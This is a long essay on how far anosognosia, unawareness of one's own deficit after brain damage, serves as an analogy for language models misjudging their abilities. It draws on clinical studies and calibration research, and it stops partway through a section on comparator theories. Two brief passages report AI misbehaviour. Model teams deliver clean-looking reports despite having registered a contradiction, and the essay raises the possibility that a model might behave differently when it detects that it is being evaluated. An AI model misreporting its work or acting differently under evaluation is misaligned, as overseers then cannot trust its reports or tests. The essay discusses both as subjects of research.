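# Where the comparison between anosognosia and AI self-assessment breaks down

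## Anosognosia and the comparison with AI self-assessment

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit, such as paralysis, blindness or memory loss, after brain damage or disease. In the form neurologists have studied most, anosognosia for hemiplegia, the patient does not acknowledge being paralysed on one side of the body, usually the left side after a stroke in the right half of the brain. In *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem*, Blakeslee (2005) describes the neuroscientist Anna Berti asking a patient whether she can raise her paralysed left arm. The patient says she can, but the arm does not move. When Berti asks whether she is raising it now, the patient again says yes.

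Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, sometimes produce text that resembles the statements of patients with anosognosia, claiming that they can do a task and then reporting success after failing at it. A few researchers have therefore started to use anosognosia as a model for how AI systems misjudge their own abilities or condition. How much the study of patients can tell us about these systems depends on what causes the patients' mistake and whether language models contain anything similar.

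### The clinical picture

The word "anosognosia" dates from 11 June 1914, when the neurologist Joseph Babinski told the Neurological Society of Paris about two women who denied the paralysis of their left side. It combines Greek roots for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". The printed version, Babinski's *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (1914), also introduced "anosodiaphoria", for patients who know about their paralysis but attach no importance to it. Others had already described the phenomenon, but Babinski identified it as a distinct condition and named it. Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?* cites von Monakow's 1885 report of patients unaware of their own blindness and Gabriel Anton's detailed descriptions from the 1890s.

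Babinski described his patients cautiously, writing that they were unaware or appeared to be unaware of their paralysis. Historians still disagree about how far this caution went. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, say he concluded that the unawareness was neither feigned nor concealed, while Viader thinks he never quite decided.

Clinicians have since applied the term to conditions other than paralysis. People with Anton's syndrome are blind from brain damage but do not accept it. Patients with Korsakoff syndrome may deny severe memory loss, and those with Wernicke's aphasia can be unaware that their language is impaired. A study that Viader includes looked at transient global amnesia, a sudden and temporary loss of memory with no known cause. Of 36 patients whom researchers saw during the episode or recovery, 31 did not report a memory problem even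 when asked directly, and 11 of those 31 still reported none after failing to recall a story. Yet the patients were anxious and low in mood, which may mean that they had registered something about their condition.

Such splits also occur in paralysis. Some patients deny the paralysis but still stay in bed, while others admit to it but behave as if it did not exist. A patient can be unaware of one deficit and fully aware of another. The unawareness also comes and goes, so a patient who acknowledges a deficit may deny it a few minutes later.

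Clinicians diagnose anosognosia mostly through conversation. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, trace the standard four-point scale to Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues. A patient scores 0 for mentioning the paralysis in reply to a general question about their health, 1 for mentioning it only when the examiner asks about the limb, 2 for acknowledging it only after the examiner has demonstrated it, and 3 for never acknowledging it. Berti's later interview adds a confrontation. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* gives the examiner's wording as "Please touch my hand with your left hand. Have you done it?"

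Two patients examined in *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) illustrate what the scores mean. A man with a score of 3, asked whether he could move his left hand, took hold of it with his right hand and shook it vigorously. A woman with a score of 2 conceded after insistent questioning that her arm did not move well, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". Holé and colleagues classified her as having anosodiaphoria, which suggests how blurred the border between that condition and anosognosia can be in practice.

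These interviews have known faults. After several rounds, patients can learn which answers the examiner expects and so falsely appear to have recovered awareness. Patients who are fully aware of their paralysis may not mention it because they are more worried about pain. Interviews also work badly for people with damage to the left hemisphere, many of whom have lost some language. Researchers instead showed 33 such patients drawings of two-handed tasks, asked them to rate how well they could do each one, and compared the ratings with a caregiver's. On this test, 40% showed signs of anosognosia. Published estimates of how many patients with right-hemisphere damage have the condition range from 15% to 54.1%, a spread that Beccherle and colleagues attribute to the method of assessment.

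The time since the stroke matters at least as much. Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, screened 337 people with right-hemisphere strokes at two Swiss hospitals. They enrolled the 58 who had a weak or paralysed left arm and were fit to be tested, and assessed them on Bisiach's scale.

| | About 3 days | About 1 week | About 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients examined | 50 | 44 | 19 |
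| Score 0 (volunteers the deficit) | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| Score 1 (reports it when asked about the limb) | 18% | 25% | 6% |
| Score 2 (only after demonstration) | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Score 3 (never) | 18% | 7% | 5% |

If scores of 2 and 3 count as clear unawareness, 32% of patients were clearly unaware at three days, 18% at one week and 5% (one patient) at six months. Only 14 people took part in all three rounds, so these figures do not follow one fixed group. A few patients in the later rounds had also regained most of their strength. Leaving them out raises the later figures to 21% and 7%, which is still a steep fall from 32%.

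Vocat and colleagues also had patients rate from 0 to 10 how well they could drink from a glass, comb their hair, clap and open a bottle, and compared the answers with a clinician's ratings. In the first days, 69% overrated themselves before trying the tasks, 54% just after trying, and 47% 15 minutes later. Nobody overrated the healthy right hand. So these patients had a specific false belief about one part of themselves rather than being boastful or confused in general, and trying and failing corrected that belief in only some of them.

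### How a language model is made

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. If it outputs "I am good at chess", it does so because people have written similar sentences about themselves.

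Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Trainers first have the model imitate examples of good replies. They then let it produce its own replies and adjust its weights towards the ones preferred by human raters, or by other models standing in for them. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Much recent post-training also uses mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the result and reward success directly. Trainers also settle on a persona, the character the model answers as, with a name, a manner and a set of things to say about what it is. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the text in the model's context changes during a conversation.

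Pretraining has no step that measures what the finished model can do and corrects its self-descriptions to match. It could hardly have one, because people wrote most of the training text before the model existed. Post-training can add this correction, for example by rewarding the model when its stated confidence matches its results, but trainers have to build it in. People develop a version of it without deliberate design, through decades of reaching for things and grasping or missing them.

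### Three kinds of self-assessment

"Self-assessment" covers several tasks, and a model might do well at some and badly at others. Before starting a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, a model can predict whether it will succeed. It can state how confident it is in an answer it has just produced. It can also report on an internal state, such as whether someone has altered its weights or what its activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs) represent at that moment.

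Researchers can check a model's predictions and confidence by comparing its stated probabilities with its graded work. Calibration means that the probabilities match the results, so a model should pass about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Discrimination means giving higher estimates to the tasks the model will pass than to the ones it will fail. A model that gives every task a 70% chance and passes 70 out of 100 has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its estimates are useless for choosing which tasks to give it. Reports of internal states are harder to grade. The experimenter has to know the state by some other route, usually by having caused it, and has to rule out that the model inferred it from outside evidence, because only a report made through access to the state itself counts as introspection.

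The bedside examination has a rough counterpart for each of these. Patients predict success when they rate how well they could open a bottle. They report on an attempt just made when they answer "Have you done it?" and on a present condition when they answer "How is your left arm?" The last is the weakest match, because both patient and examiner can see the arm.

### Who makes the comparison, and for what

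*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026), from the University of Tokyo, makes the fullest use of the clinical idea so far. It tests whether a model can recognise damage to the machinery it runs on. The damage was quantization, which means storing the weights at lower precision, in this case 8 or 4 bits per number instead of the original 16. Quantization makes a model cheaper to run and, if it goes far enough, worse. The experimenters can be certain that the model has been quantized, much as a neurologist can be certain that a patient's arm does not move.

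Some patients who deny their paralysis when speaking for themselves will acknowledge it from a third-person point of view, and watching themselves on video has restored awareness in some cases. Izawa and colleagues based their tests on these clinical findings. They asked models questions such as "Are you quantized?", first with no other text and then after showing each model some of its own writing. The models did badly both times. The reasons for asking are practical, since a model that could detect changes to itself might help expose tampering, though it might also behave differently when it detected that it was in the condition evaluators test. Izawa and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is limited, because human anosognosia comes from damage to monitoring circuits that used to work, whereas language models "likely never developed them".

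*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) studies models working in teams under an orchestrator, a program that divides up the work. Some teams delivered clean-looking reports on material that contained a contradiction, even though the models' own words showed that they had registered it. Because the contradiction had been recognised, the paper calls this anosodiaphoria, indifference to a known deficit, rather than anosognosia. It expressly disclaims any suggestion that the model has a right-hemisphere lesion or lacks a feeling. The term is a sensible choice as far as it goes, but the contradiction was in the material under review, whereas Babinski's patients were indifferent to something wrong with themselves.

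An older term borrowed from neurology describes the facts that language models invent. These are usually called "hallucinations", but by 2023 there was a case for calling them "confabulation" instead. That is the term for what some patients with amnesia do when they are asked about an event they cannot remember and give a plausible story that they seem to believe. The argument was that language models do the same for a related reason. In the training text, a question about a fact tends to be accompanied by the fact, so the network learns to supply something that looks like a fact whether or not it has the real one. This at least proposes a mechanism, but one that involves training and no injury. Post-training has since given models a good deal of practice at saying that they do not know.

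### The objection that the model is merely wrong

In *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay (2025) argues against using medical terms for language models' errors. On this view, a hallucination is an abnormal experience in a being that has experiences, and a language model perceives nothing that it could misperceive. It produces likely text, some of which is false, even with no fault in the code, hardware or training. The model is "not sick", only wrong, as a regression model is when its prediction misses. A footnote rejects "confabulation" on the same grounds. Von Csefalvay also worries that people will judge software's mistakes too leniently if they attribute them to illness, as criminal law does for people through the insanity defence.

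Much of this is correct. A model can give an ordinary false answer without having a broken component, and saying that it "has anosognosia" explains nothing until somebody identifies what is missing or damaged. Anyone who concludes from a model's overconfidence alone that some monitoring part has failed is assuming what they need to show.

But the essay is about false statements about the world, and self-assessment is a narrower matter that doesn't require the disputed assumptions. If a system gives itself a 90% chance on each of a hundred tasks and passes forty, it overrates itself, whether or not it experiences anything. The claim that nothing is internally wrong also fits a model running as its makers built it better than one whose output got worse after someone reduced the precision of its weights, because the degraded model can be compared with its earlier version.

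The weakest part of the argument is the inference from what a model is trained to do to what goes on inside it. "Autocomplete on steroids" describes the training objective, in a rather outdated way that treats RLHF as minor, but not what the network learned to compute to meet that objective. Izawa and colleagues could read a model's precision from its activations even when the model's own answers about it were wrong. "Just wrong" is a poor description of a system that contains the information but doesn't reflect it in its report. This finding isn't a diagnosis, but it does raise a question about mechanism, and anosognosia research is one of the few fields where scientists have studied a similar question for a century.

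### What an analogy can support

Philosophers of science have worked out fairly well when a comparison like this one supports a conclusion. They call the familiar case the source (here, the patient) and the less familiar one the target (the model). The argument is that the source and target are alike in certain known ways and the source has some further feature, so the target probably has it too, or is at least worth checking for it.

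Counting similarities does not work as a way to judge an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, uses an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. The Earth goes round the sun, turns on its axis, has a moon and is subject to gravity. Mars shares these features, though it has two moons. Because the Earth has life, Reid thought it not unreasonable to suppose that planets like Mars have it too. But life on the Earth's surface depends on, among other things, liquid water and an atmosphere dense enough to keep that water from boiling away or freezing. Mars today has no lasting liquid water on its surface and only a thin atmosphere. Doubling Reid's list of shared features would not improve the argument, because the items on the list are not what supports life here.

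In 1966, Mary Hesse turned this into conditions for a good argument from analogy. She distinguished horizontal relations, which are the resemblances between source and target, from vertical relations, which connect the features within each. On her account, the vertical relations must be causal. The shared features must be causally connected in the source to the feature being inferred, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection holds in the target. Her other main condition is that the essential properties and causes of the source must not be among the known differences. Reid's argument fails this second condition when applied to surface life on Mars today.

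The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Hesse's causal condition on the right track but too strict, because it would exclude every analogy in mathematics. It would also have excluded Benjamin Franklin's analogy between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. In 1749, Franklin listed twelve properties that the two share and inferred, without a causal theory, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formula separates good analogies from bad ones. Bartha's own account relaxes the causal condition, but the argument must still explain how the known similarities are connected to the inferred feature in the source, and nothing important about the target may prevent the same connection from holding there.

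Hesse's stricter version is the safer guide for comparing brain damage with language models, because people mostly want to carry over causal conclusions about why a self-report is false and what would correct it. Here, the ground of a clinical inference means the cause that makes that inference sound. The inference carries over to a model if its ground is present there. Otherwise, the conclusion may still be true of the model, but the patients are not evidence for it.

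An analogy can be quite loose and still be a good reason to run an experiment. Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity with "Let the experiment be made". Izawa and colleagues show a model its own output because self-observation helps some patients, but their result doesn't depend on how alike models and patients are. Predicting that self-observation will help a model because it helps patients requires a much closer analogy.

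### Four assumptions

Clinical reasoning relies heavily on four facts about the patient in Berti's examination room, and inferences from patients to models tend to assume one or more of them without argument.

Before her stroke, the patient could raise her left arm and correctly believed that she could. So it makes sense to call her belief out of date, as explanations based on failed belief updating do, and to speak of restoring her awareness. When patients rate their ability before trying a task, they seem to draw on what they could do before they fell ill.

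Then a lesion, a localized injury to brain tissue, changed that, at a known time and in a place that a scan can show. Vocat and colleagues could compare the scans of more and less anosognosic patients, and they found that unawareness in the first days was associated with damage to the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. One explanation of anosognosia is that a comparator, which checks the predicted result of a movement against the actual one, has broken. This also assumes that the comparator used to work.

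The patient also has a body that she feels, or should feel. A healthy person knows without looking where her arm is and whether it has moved. In Vocat and colleagues' analysis, loss of that sense best accounted for anosognosia in the first days after a stroke. Asking a patient how her arm feels differs from showing her a film of it because a person can normally learn whether her arm has moved in two separate ways, by feeling it and by seeing it.

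The patient who answers Berti's question is the one whose arm is paralysed, and she will be the same person when Berti asks again a week later. A single set of language model weights, by contrast, can answer in any number of personas and run as thousands of copies at once, so it is not obvious whose ability or condition the model's answer is about.

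## Whether language models ever had accurate knowledge of their abilities

Berti's patient correctly believed she could move her left arm until a stroke made that belief false. One account of anosognosia focuses on why she doesn't revise it. That account only makes sense for someone whose belief was once true, so before applying it to a language model, we need to know whether the model ever had accurate beliefs about its abilities.

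### How patients revise their beliefs

Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, tested 26 people from London stroke wards whose left side was paralysed after a first stroke in the right hemisphere. Eleven had anosognosia and 15 did not. Each patient saw a pair of gloves, a knife and fork, or a shirt to button, all of which take two hands. They then gave three ratings, and the correct answer was 0 each time. They first rated from 0 to 10 how well they could manage the task in their current state, then had up to a minute to try it. Next they rated how well they had done and, immediately afterwards, how well they thought they could do it now that they had tried.

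Every patient went through this twice, once with the object 30 cm to the left of their midline and once with a different object 30 cm to the right. Many people with right-hemisphere damage also have neglect, meaning they do not attend to the left side of space, so the researchers expected failures on that side to make less of an impression.

The patients with anosognosia began with much higher ratings than the others. After trying, most could tell that they had failed, and they lowered their ratings about equally on both sides. The sides differed only in the final forecast. Most patients stayed close to what they had just observed when the object had been on the right, but when it had been on the left, most raised their ratings again and only three of the eleven kept them unchanged. One patient maintained that putting on gloves was perfectly possible, just not at that moment: "If we were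 at home, this would be no problem."

So a patient can notice a failure without concluding that they can't do the task. The evidence for the difference between left and right is thin, since it comes from one attempt per side by ten or eleven people and is barely statistically significant. Kirsch and colleagues also don't offer it as a full explanation of anosognosia. But the gap between "I didn't do it" and "I can't do it" is useful to look for in a language model.

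To describe how the patients revised their forecasts, the researchers used a standard rule from Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of changing beliefs in the light of evidence:

new belief = old belief + weight × (observation − old belief)

The weight lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how reliable the observation is compared with the old belief. Kirsch and colleagues calculated it once from patients' confidence ratings and once from their scores on tests of neglect. For objects on the left, the version based on neglect scores came closer to patients' actual forecasts. This result may mean less than it seems to, because the neglect score runs from 0 to 100 and the weight is 1 divided by (1 + the score). A score of only 9 gives a weight of one tenth, so the formula predicts that almost anyone with neglect will go most of the way back to their first rating.

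The weight of a belief affects how far failures lower it. Suppose a person believes she succeeds at a movement 90% of the time, and then fails ten times in a row. If her belief carries the weight of 40 past trials, it counts as 36 successes and 4 failures. Ten more failures make that 36 successes out of 50, so her estimate falls to 72%. If her belief carries the weight of only 4 past trials, it counts as 3.6 successes, and ten failures make that 3.6 out of 14, or about 26%.

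Taken literally, the rule makes the patient with anosognosia look quite reasonable. She has used her arm many thousands of times, so ten failures should hardly change her estimate. But the 15 patients without anosognosia also had a lifetime of experience, and their ratings were very low before they tried. They must have done more than add recent failures to an old tally. Presumably they had recognised that their situation had changed and that the old record no longer applied. On this reading, anosognosia is partly a failure to stop relying on evidence that used to be good.

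### Where a model's estimate comes from

The rule works the same way wherever the initial 90% came from. The patient's came from using her arm, while a language model's could come from training text written by confident people or about other AI systems. It could also come from post-training, if raters preferred answers that sounded sure, or from the model's own results on the problems it practised during reinforcement learning. Those results would be the closest to the patient's history.

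Training may not store a model's past successes and failures in a form it can use. Rewarding a model for programs that pass their tests improves its programming, but doesn't by itself teach it to report that it solves, say, 70% of problems of a given kind.

The most detailed evidence on such forecasts comes from Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In their first experiment, they showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked for the probability of solving each one in a single attempt. They warned in the prompt that wrongly predicting success could lead to a very costly mistake. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved when it separately attempted the tasks.

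Most models could still tell easier tasks from harder ones to some extent. Barkan and colleagues measured this discrimination as the chance that a model gave a higher success estimate to a task it solved than to one it failed, and most models scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Newer and larger models were not generally better at it, though within the Claude family discrimination rose and overconfidence fell as the models became more capable. The fall in overconfidence is weak evidence by itself of better self-assessment. If every Claude model had predicted an 80% success rate, the later ones would have been less overconfident just because they solved more tasks. The rise in discrimination is stronger evidence because it doesn't follow automatically from solving more tasks.

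The second experiment gave the models a chance to learn from failure. Each model played a contractor who received nine successive job offers, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers chose tasks of which the model could solve half, so accepting every job would earn nothing on average. Earlier jobs and their outcomes stayed in the model's context, and the researchers explicitly told it that a past failure was a sign of overconfidence.

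All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, but some began to behave more sensibly. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers, although its stated chances of success had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 made more money over time, mostly by turning down more work and only slightly by choosing it better. All the models' decisions roughly matched what a cautious contractor would do given the stated probabilities. Their estimates were therefore connected to their behaviour, unlike the denials of a patient who insists that she can walk but stays in bed.

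In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 multi-step software problems and re-estimated their chance of success after each step. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models gained information about the problem. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence also gradually rose on problems they later failed. Models trained to reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

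The contractor experiment looks much like the bedside one, in that the model learns that it has failed and its next forecast is still too high. But this doesn't show that the model's confidence was ever accurate. Under the updating rule, a model that starts at 90% and then sees four successes and four failures should lower its estimate to 83% if the starting estimate has the weight of 40 past trials, and to 63% if it has the weight of 4. Both figures are still too high for this set of tasks. An observer can't tell from the slow revision whether the weight came from a long record or whether the model had no record and had only absorbed a confident way of talking.

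The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the first two experiments ran without extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before predicting whether they would solve it. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports a quick test of much newer models. Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, leaving out the system prompt, the background instructions where a chat service normally supplies this information. The models named the right family but could not identify their version or their tier, such as Anthropic's small Haiku or larger Opus.

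Variengien also had models estimate their scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score as Claude Haiku 5.5, although *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of the index. Variengien then gave models web access and programming tools so they could test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released after that date.

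Variengien suggests that a model's self-description comes more from text about earlier AI systems than from its own performance. This would explain how a model could train on millions of difficult problems and still report so little about how well it does on them. It would also explain why models tend to underestimate their abilities, since text written before a model existed describes weaker systems. Such a self-description is out of date in a sense, but it was only ever true of other systems.

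There are other explanations for the low scores. A model can't have read the index scores of models released after its training data ended, so it might judge its programming ability correctly and still not know what a top model now scores. Post-training may also have trained it to give modest estimates. One way to find out would be to train otherwise identical models on text that describes AI systems as more or less capable, and see whether their self-estimates differ in the same direction.

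The underestimates Variengien found don't contradict the overestimates Barkan and colleagues found, because the models and the questions were different. A model asked whether it can solve one programming problem may imitate the confidence of people who post working solutions online, while a model asked where it ranks among AI systems may draw on old articles about AI. If this guess is right, a model could be overconfident about single tasks and underconfident about its overall level, and neither estimate would be based on its own past performance.

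### Calibration before and after post-training

The strongest evidence that models lost some accurate self-knowledge comes from the probabilities they give to answers. After a multiple-choice question, a base model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D as the next token. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that these probabilities were well calibrated in the base model and became less so after RLHF. As in a clinical history, an accurate system became less accurate after something happened to it, whether or not one regards post-training as damage.

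Later work has found the same pattern in other models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, to test six open models before and after post-training in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. An error of 0 is perfect, and 0.10 means confidence is off by ten percentage points on average. They took confidence from the models' answer probabilities, and in a separate test asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage.

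| Calibration error | Answer probabilities, base model | Answer probabilities, after post-training | Stated percentage, base model | Stated percentage, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
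| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

(The post-trained figures are for models answering in their usual chat format, and "B" stands for billions of weights.)

The first two columns show a real loss in all six models, but the third makes it harder to call this a loss of self-knowledge. When the base models had to state their confidence as a percentage, they were off by 39 points on average, so their statements about themselves were already poor before post-training. Post-training made those statements worse, bringing the error close to the 65 points a model would get by answering "90%" every time. That figure is so high because the researchers asked about each question's four options in turn, and only one was right.

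The models also changed in the opposite direction from the patient. She lost an ability, but her belief about it stayed the same. Post-training made all six models more accurate but left their probabilities less closely matched to their accuracy, so if this is a disorder of belief, it arose because the belief changed when it shouldn't have.

Base models can also be well calibrated on open questions, not just multiple-choice ones. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had models answer each open question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, even quite small ones, were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were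 overconfident. In one model family, a version trained to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version trained further on human preferences did not. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated and that the chat version's answers depended more on how a question was worded.

But the loss isn't inevitable. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a model's confidence in its own answers as the reward during post-training, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Ordinary post-training may harm calibration partly because of what it rewards. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will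 score at least as well as one that admits ignorance.

Base models may also never have been well calibrated on long reasoning, which is how models now do most of their difficult work. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason step by step through mathematics problems, calibration broke down and the models became underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common final answer across 50 attempts was nearly always right, but a much smaller share of the attempts gave that answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) instead reports strong overconfidence, with calibration errors above 0.3 in every base model it tested on mathematical reasoning. Further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the errors worse.

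Developers have published little that would settle whether the newest models have accurate knowledge of their abilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### What a calibrated answer is about

A base model may be calibrated on exam questions without having any view of its own abilities, just as a weather forecaster can be perfectly calibrated about rain without having any view of how good a forecaster she is. In an exam paper printed with its answers, the letter after "Answer:" is usually the right one. A base model that puts 70% on B is predicting that the page will continue with B, and it is calibrated if 70% of such pages do. The model could have this knowledge about questions and texts without representing itself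 as something that takes exams.

Nakkiran and colleagues make the best argument that base models implicitly "know" what they are likely to say. Suppose that whenever a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict text better if it moved some probability away from its top answer in all those cases. Training rewards that kind of improvement, so a well-trained base model should already have made it. But to make the adjustment from the first word of an answer, the network must have some information about how its possible answers are distributed before it has written any of them.

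The researchers proved one step of this argument mathematically, gave partial support for the others, and tested the idea as a whole. They trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how a model's own answers would be distributed. Models for which this was easy tended to be well calibrated. The prediction was hard when a model had to reason step by step, presumably because the network can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. So a base model seems to contain some information about its own behaviour. But this information is about which answer it will give, and it needn't be in a form the model can use when someone asks how good it is at history.

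Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also used a measure closer to self-assessment. They showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model gave to "true". The base models did fairly well, with an average error of 0.10, compared with 0.29 after post-training in the chat format. So the base models could both produce and judge answers, though they were bad at expressing their judgement as a percentage. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a similar gap. Models don't have access to their own output probabilities, though they may have an internal signal that correlates with them.

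Even so, judging whether an answer is correct is different from judging oneself, as another experiment in the same paper shows. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers to post-trained models, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured it. A base model continuing an exam paper has no replies of its own to rate more highly. So at least part of the overconfidence seems to have come with the assistant role, and there was no earlier, accurate view of the assistant for it to replace.

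If a self-model is a stored set of beliefs that a system uses to predict what it can do, calibrated answers are not a self-model. They could help form one, and trainers can try to teach a model to use them. But the evidence that post-training damages calibration is not evidence that base models knew what they could do.

### People who never had an accurate view

Some people are wrong about their abilities without having lost any. In 1792, when he was in his mid-twenties, the chemist John Dalton noticed that a geranium other people called pink looked blue to him by day and red by candlelight. His brother saw the same change, but his friends did not. Dalton had been colour-blind since birth and had used colour words all his life without realising that he saw fewer colours than most people. People born without a sense of smell may also grow up saying that flowers smell nice, because that is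 what people say about flowers, and discover only in later childhood or their teens that they can't smell. Others have been very bad at recognising faces since childhood, with no brain injury, and learn as adults that most people rely less on hair, clothes and voices than they do.

These people all took their idea of themselves from the way people around them talked, and little in ordinary life contradicted it. Their mechanism for updating beliefs is intact, and a comparison with somebody else usually corrects them eventually.

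Beginners who overrate themselves are a more familiar case. In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. The bottom quarter scored at around the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at around the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing something well often takes the same skills as judging whether one has done it well, so people who reason badly are also less able to notice it. Dunning later called this "the anosognosia of everyday life".

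Critics replied that much of the pattern could be a statistical effect. If nobody had any idea how they did and everyone guessed the 60th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is between the 12th and 13th, would overrate themselves by nearly 50 points, and the top quarter would underrate themselves by more than 25. The unskilled would seem especially unaware of their ability, even though everyone in this example is equally ignorant. Real self-estimates contain some information, but as long as they are noisy and lean towards "a bit above average", they will produce a milder version of the same pattern. Later analyses that allow for this have found a much smaller effect or none. However, Kruger and Dunning also found that a short lesson in logic made the weakest students judge their earlier performance more accurately, which a purely statistical effect would not predict.

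The criticism applies to language models too. Variengien's strong and weak Claude models gave themselves about the same score, and when all models give the same estimate, the strongest will underestimate itself most. A shared estimate learned from text they were all trained on is enough to explain this, even if the strongest model isn't especially modest.

A stroke and a lifelong misunderstanding should produce different errors. After a stroke, patients should overestimate the ability they lost, as Vocat and colleagues' patients did. People who have always relied on what others say will tend to place themselves near whatever they take to be normal, so they may overestimate or underestimate themselves, even on abilities that never changed. Recent models' underestimates of themselves fit this second pattern and are hard to reconcile with the first.

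Time should also affect a loss of self-knowledge differently from a lifelong lack of it. Unawareness of paralysis tends to fade within months and can come and go in the meantime. Colour blindness doesn't become obvious with time, but a person who learns of it does not usually go back to believing that they see all the colours. A model that has never had an accurate view of its abilities cannot recover one, so somebody would have to supply it, perhaps through training.

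Developers can save copies of a model throughout its training, so they can check its history more directly than neurologists can check a patient's. If a model once described its abilities accurately, some earlier copy should describe them better than the current model does. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiments, the base models gave less inaccurate percentages than the post-trained models, but their percentages were still far from correct.

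Developers should also be able to recreate the patient's situation deliberately. They could train a model until it predicted its own success accurately, then reduce the precision of its weights until it began to fail at tasks it used to pass. If its predictions stayed the same, they would describe abilities the model had lost.

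## Whether language models have a monitor that could fail

When Berti asks her patient whether she is raising her left arm right now, the patient says yes. An outdated belief about what she can do doesn't fully explain that answer, because she is describing a movement she thinks is happening. Most people would notice within a second that the arm hadn't moved. One family of theories attributes anosognosia to a failure of the monitor that notices this. Before applying such a theory to a language model, we need to know whether the model has a comparable monitor.

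### The comparator account

When a healthy person decides to raise an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict how the movement will feel and look. A comparator then checks this prediction against feedback from the senses. If the two differ slightly, the motor system adjusts the movement without the person noticing. If they differ a lot, the person becomes aware that the arm did not do what they intended, or that something else moved it.

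Theories of this kind generally agree that patients with anosognosia still intend to move and predict the movement, as Preston and Newport explain in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (2014). The arm stays still, but the patient's experience follows the prediction, so it seems to her that she has moved. The theories disagree about why such a large mismatch makes no difference to her.

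Perhaps the comparator is broken and never computes a mismatch. Preston and Newport object that patients commonly regain awareness after a few weeks, which would be impossible if the stroke had destroyed the comparator. Their objection isn't decisive, because brain tissue that stops working after a stroke sometimes starts working again.

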